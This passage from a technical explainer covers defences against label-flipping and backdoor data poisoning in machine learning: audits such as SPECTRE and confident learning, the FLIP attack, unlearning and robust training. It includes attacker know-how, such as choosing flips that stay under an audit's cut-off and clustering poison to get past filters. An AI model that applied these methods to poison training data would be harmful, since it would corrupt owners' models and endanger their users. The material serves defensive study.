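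$$\tau_i=\frac{h_i^\top Qh_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how all the rescaled examples vary, and $\alpha$ controls how much weight the score gives to the directions with the most variation. When $\alpha$ is 0, the score measures distance from the centre equally in all directions, while at very large values it uses only the direction with the most variation. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4.

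They tested the three methods on a backdoor that changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled them as deer. The training set had 5,000 clean deer pictures. The table shows the attack success rate after removal and retraining:

| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
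| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the two older methods made the backdoor more effective because they removed clean pictures and left most of the poison. The experiment based the number of removals on the true number of poisoned pictures, which a real owner would not know. But SPECTRE identified the poisoned class by itself in every attack that had succeeded more than 33% of the time.

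These methods normally need a network trained on the suspect data. In Dey and Islam's tests, training the network took 56 minutes, and SPECTRE's calculation then took 2.2 seconds. A frozen encoder would avoid this training, but it has not learned the trigger, so it may not separate the poisoned group. Dey and Islam found that using one did not help spectral signatures or activation clustering.

### Results on accidental errors

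In a 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten test sets. On average, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels they checked as errors, but the share varied widely: 15 of 100 for handwritten digits, 54 of 275 for CIFAR-10's small images, 2,916 of 5,440 for ImageNet and 82 of 93 for a collection of news posts. Reviewers had to check only 11% of ImageNet's 50,000 labels. Many false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual examples, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit.

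That study could not measure how many errors the audit missed, because reviewers checked only flagged labels. Pickler and colleagues measured this in 2025 on data with known errors. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would correct every error among them. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that remained:

| Data and share of wrong labels | Loss at end of training | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning |
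|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors, 20% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other, 20% | 13.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, real errors, 9% | 33.9 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| Clothing pictures, real errors, 38% | 32.3 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| Food pictures, real errors, 19% | 43.8 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

The confident-learning column uses the version that flags the least confident examples in each class. Confident learning normally determines how many examples to flag, so fixing that number could have put it at a disadvantage. But when Pickler and colleagues used the number it determined for CIFAR-10N, it still missed 38% of the errors, compared with 31% for the margin. Cross-validation often made other scores worse, perhaps because each model had less training data.

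Every method missed more of the real errors than of the random ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found a similar gap for software that locates objects in pictures, where the errors include missing and misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels.

### Why chosen errors are harder to find

Unlike a tired annotator, an attacker can choose label errors to avoid an audit. An attacker with the same public encoder and similar data can estimate each flip's score in advance and use only flips that fall below the likely cut-off. Some scores can also miss flipped examples that are copies of each other, and flips near the boundary between two classes can look like ordinary disagreements between annotators.

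Deliberate false labels that an audit misses may also do more harm than random errors. If an audit misses 7% of 1,000 random errors, the 70 it misses will probably have little effect on a model trained on 50,000 examples. The five false labels in the TikTok attack did far more harm. An audit could find hundreds of accidental errors in the same data, miss those five and still have high recall. An owner should therefore also test the audit with planted label flips that match the threat model, including groups of copies.

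### Giving the list to reviewers

Reviewers should receive the examples in order from most to least suspicious, with ties in random order. A separate list for each group in the threat model, such as messages imitating the bank, would stop errors elsewhere from using up the whole review budget. The owner should also mix in an unmarked random sample, as when building a trusted set, so that reviewers do not assume every label on the list is wrong.

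Northcutt and colleagues let reviewers choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither, and showed them clear examples of both classes. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers supported it. A poisoned model's suggestion may be wrong, so an owner worried about attacks should show it only to the expert who settles disagreements.

Near-identical examples should appear together, even if only one of them has a high score. Chen and colleagues propose showing thumbnails of the pictures in a suspicious cluster as a mosaic, along with an average image. In one mosaic of pictures labelled as speed-limit signs, a reviewer could see at a glance that they were all stop signs with a yellow note stuck to them.

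## Removing suspect labels and testing the retrained model

Reviewers rarely have time to check every label that an audit flags. The owner can delete the unchecked examples, relabel them, or give them less weight in training.

Suppose 1,500 of a phishing filter's 50,000 training labels are wrong, and an audit flags 1,350 of them along with 2,425 correct ones. The table shows what happens if the owner treats all 3,775 flagged examples in the same way:

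| Action | Wrong labels left in training | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,500 | 0 |
| Delete | 150 | 2,425 |
| Train with a weight of 0.1 | As strong as 285 | As many as 2,183 |
| Relabel | 2,575 | 2,425 |
| Send to reviewers who make no mistakes | 150 | 0 |

Giving a flagged example a weight of 0.1 multiplies its loss by 0.1, so ten flagged examples affect the model about as much as one ordinary example.

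*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed relabelling suspicious examples automatically. This keeps every example, but here it would turn 2,425 correct labels into wrong ones, more than the attacker flipped. With two classes, relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

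Deletion is safer when an audit raises many false alarms, but the correctly labelled examples it removes are often unusual, and the model has few similar ones to learn from. A sensible policy is to send reviewers the groups that matter most in the threat model, delete other examples that score above a cut-off, and keep a copy of everything deleted in case the cut-off was too strict.

### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

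The most detailed study of deletion concerns an attack called FLIP. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP as a way to plant a backdoor without altering any training images. The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searches for false labels that would push a model trained on clean images towards the same backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, flipping 1,000 labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. The success rate was 87.2% with 500 flips and 12.4% with 150. The choice of pictures mattered a great deal, since relabelling 1,500 pictures at random gave a success rate of only 23.0%.

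The attacker also needs to know much of the training data. An attack that flipped 1,500 labels succeeded 92.4% of the time when the attacker had access to 60% of the pictures, but only 21.8% of the time with access to 20%.

Jha and colleagues tested three defences that search a trained network's features for unusual groups. With 1,500 labels flipped, the attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time against two of the defences, but only 1.7% of the time against the third, SPECTRE. They recommended SPECTRE but did not report how much correct data it deleted.

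### Changing only the features

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, released in October 2026, Dey and Islam reproduced the FLIP attack by flipping 1,500 labels (3% of the total) and got an attack success rate of 99.7%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. They attacked four pairs of classes, such as truck→deer, in which the attacker wants the model to classify trucks with the trigger as deer.

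They wanted to know whether audits struggle with this attack because of the scores they calculate or the features they read. They therefore kept the flipped labels and the scores the same and changed only the features. These are the results for dog→cat:

| Source of the features | Neighbour audit, AUROC | Neighbour audit, AUPRC | Class-average audit, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
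| Frozen encoder | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Same type of network, trained on clean labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The class-average audit, which Dey and Islam call a prototype audit, is the version that ignores the 20% of each class farthest from its average. Both audits were nearly useless on the poisoned network's features but worked much better on the frozen encoder's.

The clean-label network is only a control, since an owner with clean labels would not need an audit. Its results show that this type of network can produce useful features for finding errors. The other network's features became poor because it had learned to fit the false labels.

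The poisoned network's loss on each label identified false labels slightly better than its features did, but still poorly. To catch 90% of the false labels on dog→cat, an owner using the loss would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 2,082 using the prototype audit on the frozen encoder's features.

### What remained after retraining

Dey and Islam then deleted the flagged pictures and trained a new model on the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs:

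| Pair and defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer, none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| truck→deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| dog→cat, none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| dog→cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

A model trained on entirely clean labels has an accuracy of 92.57%, so on truck→deer the prototype audit recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. The clean model mistakes 0.1% of trucks with the trigger for deer and 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. The 24.30% attack success rate on dog→cat therefore includes some ordinary misclassification, but most of it comes from the backdoor. On the other two pairs, car→truck and cat→dog, 24.6% and 24.4% of attack attempts still succeeded.

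The audit route was also quicker. Running the encoder, scoring the labels and training the final model took 1.08 times as long as one training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as one run because it needs a network trained on the poisoned data before it can score anything.

The comparison may exaggerate how much data SPECTRE needs to delete. Dey and Islam removed 20% of every class, although the attack put nearly all its false labels in one or two classes. When they ran SPECTRE on dog→cat with the target class specified, it caught 82.8% of the false labels and deleted 1,739 correct ones, which is roughly competitive with the prototype audit. No owner would know the target class in advance, but Hayase and colleagues' original SPECTRE includes a step that tries to identify the poisoned class, and an owner using it might delete far fewer pictures.

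To explain why some pairs were harder, Dey and Islam counted how many pictures in the source class an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most of their neighbours. The count was 0 for truck→deer, 72 for car→truck, 82 for cat→dog and 265 for dog→cat. Some pictures of dogs look enough like correctly labelled cats to go unnoticed among them, but no picture of a truck looks that much like a deer.

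A count of zero might therefore predict that an audit will remove the whole attack, but the evidence comes from only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs with that count. Larger counts did not predict how much of the attack would remain. Calculating the count also requires clean labels, so an owner cannot use it to check a suspect data set.

### Setting a removal budget

A *removal budget* is the number of examples the owner is willing to delete. Researchers often base it on the true number of poisoned labels, which a real owner does not know. An owner can choose the budget without that number in several ways.

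The owner can use a fixed rule that deletes every example whose label differs from those of more than half its neighbours. In Dey and Islam's tests, this rule flagged 2,981 pictures on truck→deer, including 91.3% of the false labels, and 2,728 on dog→cat, including 67.7%. They let the prototype audit flag the same number of pictures in each test to produce the figures in the table above.

If wrong labels mostly score high and correct ones low, a program can use the distribution of scores to find the cut-off that best separates the two groups. *Otsu's method*, a standard way to do this, caught 95.7% of the false labels on dog→cat but flagged 5,917 pictures, more than three quarters of them correctly labelled. Dey and Islam did not retrain a model with these pictures removed, so it is unclear whether the extra deletions would have helped.

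The owner can score a trusted set of examples known to be correct, then set the cut-off so that only a chosen share of them would be flagged. With 1,000 trusted examples, the audit caught 81.9% of the false labels on dog→cat at a 5% limit, but only 38.8% at a 2% limit.

If an attacker could supply 1,600 false labels and about 40% of the examples an audit flags are mislabelled, the owner would have to delete roughly 4,000 examples to remove all the false labels. An owner who cannot spare that many needs a more precise audit or more reviewers.

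How the owner divides deletions between classes can matter as much as the total number deleted. SPECTRE's scores, for example, are comparable only within a class. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 pictures with the highest SPECTRE scores overall on dog→cat, they removed 23.3% of the false labels. Deleting the same number of top-scoring pictures from the poisoned class alone would have removed 80.5%.

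### Why the retrained model is the test

An audit with a better detection score can leave a worse model. Dey and Islam gave five audits the same features and the same budget of 2,728 deletions on dog→cat, then retrained a model after each:

| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.72% | 56.9% |
| Disagreement with neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
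| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.74% | 23.0% |
| Class averages without outliers | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but the owner deletes only those at the top.

AUPRC was a better guide because it depends more on the top of the list. It separated the class-average audits from the others but did not order the audits correctly within each group. Some of the smaller differences within groups may be due to chance. Attack success after the last audit in the table had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points over three runs, about the same as the gap between the two class-average audits.

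An owner can't measure attack success directly, because only the attacker knows the trigger. One solution is to rehearse the defence on a copy of labels believed to be clean. The owner flips some of them to match the threat model, runs the audit, deletes what it flags and retrains. Because the owner chose the flips and the target, they can easily test whether the attack still works.

For the real data, the owner can compare the retrained model with two others, one trained on all the data and one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random. The second comparison shows how much of any loss in accuracy comes from having less data. The owner should train all three models with the same settings, several times each, and test them on a trusted set. The phishing provider should separately test mail imitating the bank, since an improvement there might barely change overall accuracy.

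### When the attacker knows the audit

Dey and Islam also tested an adaptive attacker who had the encoder and the audit's scoring code and flipped only labels that would score below the cut-off. When the attacker set out to evade the prototype audit, that audit caught 1.4% of the false labels on dog→cat. The neighbour audit, which had done worse in the earlier tests, caught 58.5% of the same labels. At the same cut-off for false alarms, an attacker could hide 579 flips from the prototype audit but only five from the neighbour audit.

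Using an audit that the attacker had not planned for caught more false labels but did not produce a safer model. In a further test, the attacker planned around the prototype audit and the owner deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the false labels and the prototype audit caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

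Dey and Islam conclude that catching more false labels stops helping past a certain point. The three harder pairs fit this pattern, because the audit detected false labels better on some than on others, but attack success ended up about the same on all three. Nobody has yet shown where that point lies for other data.

Staying hidden made the adaptive attack much less effective. Deletion lowered its success rate by only four or five percentage points in these tests, so it would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even without deletion, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the audit. A stronger attacker might do better, since this one could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and did not repeat FLIP's search with the audit in mind.

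All these results come from one data set, one type of network and one poisoning budget. Dey and Islam also tested a second trigger, a small patch in one corner, but drew no conclusions from it because its attack success was only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues reported for patches in all four corners. The encoder also had an unusual advantage on CIFAR-10, because comparing images with their neighbours in the encoder's features classifies 96.3% of them correctly with no further training. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, so it is still unknown whether relabelling or down-weighting would remove what remained of the attack.

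### Attacks built to pass through filters

Attackers who can write whole examples have more freedom than those who can only flip labels. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who add examples to a training set before the owner runs an automatic filter. They call removing suspicious examples before training *data sanitisation*.

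In one study, five filters each deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class. The attacker added only 3% poisoned data, so each filter could have deleted all of it. The attacks still raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review sentiment classifier from 12% to 29%.

The five filters failed for two reasons. Three of them judged an example by its distance to its neighbours, the model's loss on it, or how well it fitted the main patterns in the data. A tight cluster of poisoned examples can pass all three, just as copies of one mislabelled example can pass a label audit. The other two compared examples with class averages, which barely change when 3% of the data is poisoned. The attacker got past these two by calculating which examples would do the most damage while staying just inside the cut-off.

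An attack can be just as strong when its poisoned examples are clustered together. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic models, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned examples can produce the same model with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that the examples it accepts in each class form a convex region, so any point between two accepted examples is also accepted. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve the problem because the attacker can make each copy slightly different.

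These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, so the results describe a worst case. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters all failed to get past them. Some data is also harder to poison. Previous work had shown that on two image sets, no attack of this size could do much damage if the owner used both class-average filters. The poisoned emails existed only as word counts, so a person who read them might notice that they made no sense.

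The researchers point out that an attacker could also use poisoned examples to make a filter discard especially useful clean ones, but they did not include this in their attacks.

### Testing the effect of each example

An owner can test whether an example harms the model rather than whether it looks unusual. In *Reject on Negative Impact* (RONI), the owner trains one model with a suspect example and one without it, then compares their accuracy on examples with trusted labels. If adding the example lowers accuracy by more than a set threshold, the owner rejects it. Researchers proposed RONI to protect spam filters. It should work well when a single example can do a lot of damage.

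RONI is much weaker when false labels do harm only in combination. Suppose an attacker needs 20 false labels to move one message across a filter's decision boundary. Adding any one of them to a clean sample changes nothing, so RONI accepts all 20.

Suciu and colleagues tested RONI against StingRay, their clean-label attack on the Drebin malware detector. Successful attacks used an average of 77 altered apps, each of which had little effect alone. RONI often ran out of time, so they report results for 97 successful attacks on which it finished. It detected none of the poisoned apps and fixed none of the 97 attacks.

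They also designed *Targeted RONI* for owners who already know of one input that the model gets wrong (the target). It trains models on small samples of the data and keeps only the samples whose models get the target right. It then adds one suspect example to each sample, retrains, and rejects the example if too many of the new models get the target wrong. It fixed 15% of the 97 attacks.

The targeted version fixed 40% of attacks on a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, but it cut the model's F1 score by about a third. Neither version was practical for the researchers' image classifier, because each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 networks.

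The test may have understated how well ordinary RONI works, because it left out the trusted examples that RONI was designed to use. But trusted examples would probably not have helped much on Drebin, where the attacks hardly changed overall accuracy. An owner could test suspect examples in groups instead of one at a time, for example by adding or removing all of one account's labels at once.

### Rolling back and retraining

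If the owner discovers poisoning after a model is in use, the quickest response is to stop automatic retraining and restore the last version from before the attack. The phishing provider could do this in minutes if it had kept last month's model. The older model would miss newer kinds of phishing, and it would not be safe if the attack had started earlier than anyone realised. The owner should therefore test it on the inputs that revealed the attack before relying on it.

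The next step is to remove the poisoned labels and retrain the model. If the provider has a signed record of who supplied each label, it can delete every label from a dishonest account, including false ones that no audit flagged.

Retraining works only if the owner removes enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that, after 1% of a training set was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm, even though the rest made up only about 0.2% of the data. FLIP may be less persistent, since flipping 150 labels (0.3% of the training set) succeeded only 12.4% of the time.

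### Why unlearning has mostly failed

Retraining a large model can be too expensive to repeat after every incident. *Machine unlearning* changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples, ideally with far less computation than retraining.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and most of them on a small language model. They made the task easier than in practice by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training computation. No method matched retraining on every attack.

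The simplest method, which continues training on the clean examples, did fairly well against an availability attack that had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training raised accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch, while two other methods reduced it to chance. But continued training usually failed against targeted attacks, even when it kept accuracy on clean data high.

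Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters much farther than randomly chosen clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. They also move the parameters in a direction almost perpendicular to the direction clean examples move them, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

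Most of those attacks altered examples without flipping their labels. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, includes cases with 2,500 and 5,000 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, again with every flip identified. One method worked with 2,500 flips but could not maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000. Success also varied widely with the type of attack.

Retraining can leave a backdoor in place when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (November 2026) tests an exact removal method on small networks. In all 96 comparisons, the method produced the same model as retraining without the listed examples, so it also kept the backdoor when the list was incomplete. With only 10% of the poison identified, a different edit to the model reduced attack success to 1.2–18.0% on handwritten digits and 7.7–29.9% on pictures of clothing. Retraining and two other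 methods left it at 36.5–99.7%.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) also presents a method for incomplete lists of poisoned data. It removed poison more effectively than the method it was based on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tests, the older method had removed one simple backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated data identified.

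Some repairs try to remove a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger and training the model to ignore it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that this left attack success above 95% for three backdoors on CIFAR-10, because a model can respond to many triggers besides the one the owner reconstructs. Another common method, training the model to get the poisoned examples wrong, can redirect a backdoor to a different class, according to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

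*InstantForget* (2026) compares four published repairs and finds none that works on every type of trigger. Its own method, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, had the lowest attack success rate for each type. However, 27.7% of attacks with one trigger still succeeded, and the method reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

Unlearning sometimes works as well as retraining. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), an unlearning method for models trained across many devices cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to about 10%, the same as retraining from scratch. A model's owner could try such a method first and compare the result with a retrained model on a planted attack.

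An attacker may also try to slow down recovery. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply data designed to make unlearning take longer and then ask the owner to delete it. The attack works on methods whose running time depends on the data, so an owner who uses such a method should set a time limit and keep enough computing power available for a full retraining run.

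## Training a model that tolerates wrong labels

Deleting suspect examples throws away correct labels and still misses some false ones. An owner can instead keep every example and train the model in a way that limits how much any label can change it. These methods usually make the model somewhat less accurate, and many need an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Limiting each example's influence

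*Regularisation* adds a penalty on complicated models, like the $\lVert f\rVert^2$ in the attacker's two-level problem, so that a model cannot change sharply to fit a few labels. An SVM also caps the weight of each training example. Lowering the cap reduces the influence of false labels, but also of correct labels on rare examples. Regularisation needs almost no extra computation beyond trying several settings, but an attacker can overcome a cap by spreading the same effect over more examples.

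Under *differential privacy*, changing one training example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's effect on a training step and adding random noise, which slows training and lowers accuracy. For $k$ changed examples, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one false label can change a probability by at most 11%, but the limit for 100 false labels is a factor of about 22,000, which gives no protection. An online textbook from eCampusOntario gives the same warning about attacks that need many poisoned examples.

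A *bounded loss* has a maximum value, so a label that the model finds very unlikely cannot dominate training. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the usual loss $-\ln p$ has no maximum, while $1-p$ never exceeds 1. The table also gives each label's pull, meaning how fast the loss changes as the model's log-odds change:

| Probability of the recorded label | Usual loss | Its pull | Bounded loss | Its pull |
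|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the model gives a label a probability of 1%, that label's gradient is about 100 times smaller under the bounded loss than under cross-entropy. If two-class labels flip at random with probability $\eta$, the average bounded loss becomes $\eta+(1-2\eta)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. When $\eta$ is below one half, the flips don't change how models rank by average loss, and the same is true of ranking by error rate.

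The bounded loss takes no longer to calculate, but training may need more steps. The model may also never learn rare kinds of phishing, because their correct labels, like wrong ones, have little influence on training. An adaptive attacker can flip labels where the model is unsure, since those labels influence training most.

A *trimmed loss* ignores the examples with the highest losses, recalculating which ones to ignore as training proceeds. In the six-file example, relabelling the malicious file that scores 8 as benign moved the cut to 6.125, so the scanner missed a new malicious file that scored 6. If each file's loss is its distance from its class average, the relabelled file has the highest loss. Ignoring it lowers the cut to 5.25, and the scanner catches the new file.

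The attacker could instead leave the original labels alone and add three files that score 8, all labelled benign. The benign average rises to 4.5, and the file farthest from its class average is the genuine benign file that scores 0. Ignoring that file moves the cut from 6.75 to 7.2, so trimming strengthens the attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey of attacks on machine learning, treats poisoned examples as outliers that robust statistics can counter, but mislabelled examples that resemble one another may not be outliers. As with deletion, the owner has to guess how many examples to ignore.

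### Correcting for the rate of wrong labels

If the owner knows how often each kind of mistake happens, training can allow for it. Suppose 30% of phishing messages carry the label "legitimate" and 10% of legitimate ones carry the label "phishing". A *label-change matrix* records these rates, with a row for each true label and a column for each recorded one:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

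Take 1,000 messages with the same features, 600 of them phishing. The recorded labels call 420 of the phishing messages and 40 of the legitimate ones phishing, or 46% of the total. An ordinary model would learn that such messages have a 46% chance of being phishing, and would deliver them. The correction instead adjusts the model's true-label probability $p$ until it predicts the recorded share $q$:

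$$q=0.7p+0.1(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.46-0.1}{0.6}=60\%$$

The corrected filter blocks these messages. With more classes, training multiplies the model's probabilities by the matrix before calculating the loss, which adds almost no computation.

In 2018 Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues showed how to estimate the matrix from a trusted set. They trained a first model on the suspect labels and ran it on the trusted examples. Its average prediction for the trusted examples of each class gave that class's row of the matrix. They then trained a second model, using the corrected loss on the suspect labels and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones. The method therefore requires an extra training run as well as the trusted set.

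The correction magnifies errors in the estimate when labels are very noisy. The denominator above is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If both rates were 45%, it would be 0.1, and an error of two percentage points in $q$ would become an error of 20 points in $p$.

A more serious problem is that the matrix contains only averages for each class, while an attacker chooses individual examples. In the phishing provider's weekly data, the criminal group's 1,600 false labels are 6.25% of the 25,600 labels on phishing messages, if every other label is correct. All the false labels are on mail imitating one bank, so only 2,000 of those 3,600 messages, or 56%, are labelled "phishing". The correction divides by 0.9375, which raises the figure to 59%, but the true figure is 100%. If the group supplied 2,600 false labels, the corrected figure would be 48%, and the filter would deliver the messages.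 Dividing by 0.9375 would also raise scores for mail that was not attacked, so a kind of message that is phishing 48% of the time would score 51%, and the filter would block it.

A separate matrix for mail imitating this bank would give the right answer, because the error rate for that mail is 44%. But the owner would need to know which group to measure, and an attacker could choose a narrower group.

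Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested a related correction that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed for SVMs in 2011. It assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability $\mu$, and multiplies the similarity between each pair of different examples by $(1-2\mu)^2$, the average effect of such flips. Bal and colleagues set $\mu$ to the true share of false labels, which a model's owner would not know in practice.

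On Moon, a set of artificial points in two interlocking crescents, the correction lowered accuracy on clean data from 96.8% to 94.0%. When an attack flipped 25% of the labels, chosen for their distance from the boundary between the classes, accuracy was 69.3% with the correction and 71.7% with an ordinary SVM. The correction helped against some other attacks, raising accuracy from 88.6% to 93.0% against one that flipped 10% of the labels. It can therefore help even when its assumption of random flips is wrong, but an owner cannot rely on it to do so.

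### Rehearsing the attack during training

Bal and colleagues' own method, FLORAL, trains an SVM against label flips that a simulated attacker chooses. The SVM classifies an item $x$ by comparing it with the training examples:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$, $k$ measures similarity, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Examples with a weight above zero are the *support vectors*, and those with the largest weights do most to determine the boundary. After one ordinary training round to set the weights, FLORAL repeats four steps:

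1. The simulated attacker lists the $B$ training examples with the largest weights.
2. It picks $k$ of them at random and flips their labels. In the experiments, $B$ was twice $k$.
3. The SVM changes its weights slightly to fit the altered labels better, keeping every weight between zero and the cap and the total weight of the two classes equal.
4. The program restores the recorded labels, and the next round begins with the new weights.

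The simulated flips change from round to round, so the SVM cannot depend heavily on any one label. If the data is already poisoned, a simulated flip can also turn a false label back into a correct one. Bal and colleagues found that this happened to 25–35% of the false labels in the Moon dataset.

The researchers call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. They prove that the weights settle at an equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and takes small enough steps. The proof does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

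They tested FLORAL on 500 Moon training points, on pictures of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and on 20,000 film reviews. A language model called RoBERTa turned each review into 768 features. The simulated attacker flipped between 1% and 25% of the labels per round, in addition to the false labels already in the data. The comparison methods included an SVM that gives suspicious examples less weight, a filter based on clustering, Paudice and colleagues' relabelling method, and neural networks. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

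| Data | False labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% (weighted SVM) |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% (weighted SVM and clustering filter) |
| Moon | 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 85.3% (neural network trained on altered inputs) |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% (relabelling) |
| Digits | 25% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% (clustering filter) |
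| Film reviews | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 85.9% (weighted SVM) |

FLORAL lost almost no accuracy on clean data and helped most when a large share of the labels was false. On the film reviews, the accuracy of RoBERTa's own classifier fell to 77.2%, but an ordinary SVM trained on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so FLORAL's game-based training accounts for only about half a percentage point of the improvement. If RoBERTa learned those features from clean labels, all the SVMs benefited from clean labels that a real model owner would not have.

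The tests favour FLORAL in two other ways. The digits experiment used the same kind of attack that FLORAL simulates in training. For Moon, the researchers reported the size of simulated attack that gave the best results. Small simulated attacks worked best on clean data and large ones on heavily poisoned data, so an owner would have to guess how bad the poisoning was to choose a size. The SVM's other settings also mattered, since changing the width of its similarity measure raised the ordinary SVM's accuracy at 25% poisoning from 65.1% to 71.7%, a larger gain than FLORAL's.

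Other methods sometimes did better than FLORAL. Against the alfa attack, with 10% of the Moon labels flipped, relabelling reached 95.4% and FLORAL 90.2%. None of the attackers chose which labels to flip with FLORAL in mind, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. The simulated attacker knows the SVM's weights, but it attacks only during training and follows a fixed rule.

Choosing the flips adds little work to each round, but the whole procedure compares every pair of examples. With 20,000 reviews, it computes 400 million similarities in each of 1,000 rounds.

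*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) proposes SecureLearn, a broader method for decision trees, random forests and other models. It relabels examples using their seven nearest neighbours, removes outliers and adds slightly altered copies of examples near the boundary. The thesis reports at least 90% accuracy in every test and an average accuracy loss of 3%, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. The main results table has identical rows for one comparison method on two very different data sets, flower measurements and handwritten digits.

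The 90% figure is also misleading because the thesis's accuracy formula counts true negatives. A model that gets 43% of digits wrong could still score about 91%, and one SecureLearn model recognised only about 57% of digits on average across the ten classes. In one test, SecureLearn corrected as few as 16% of the false labels. Paracha also did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

### Choosing a kind of model

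Even without an added defence, some kinds of model tolerate wrong labels better than others. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten models to sort 8,054 malicious Windows programs into seven families. They randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each family.

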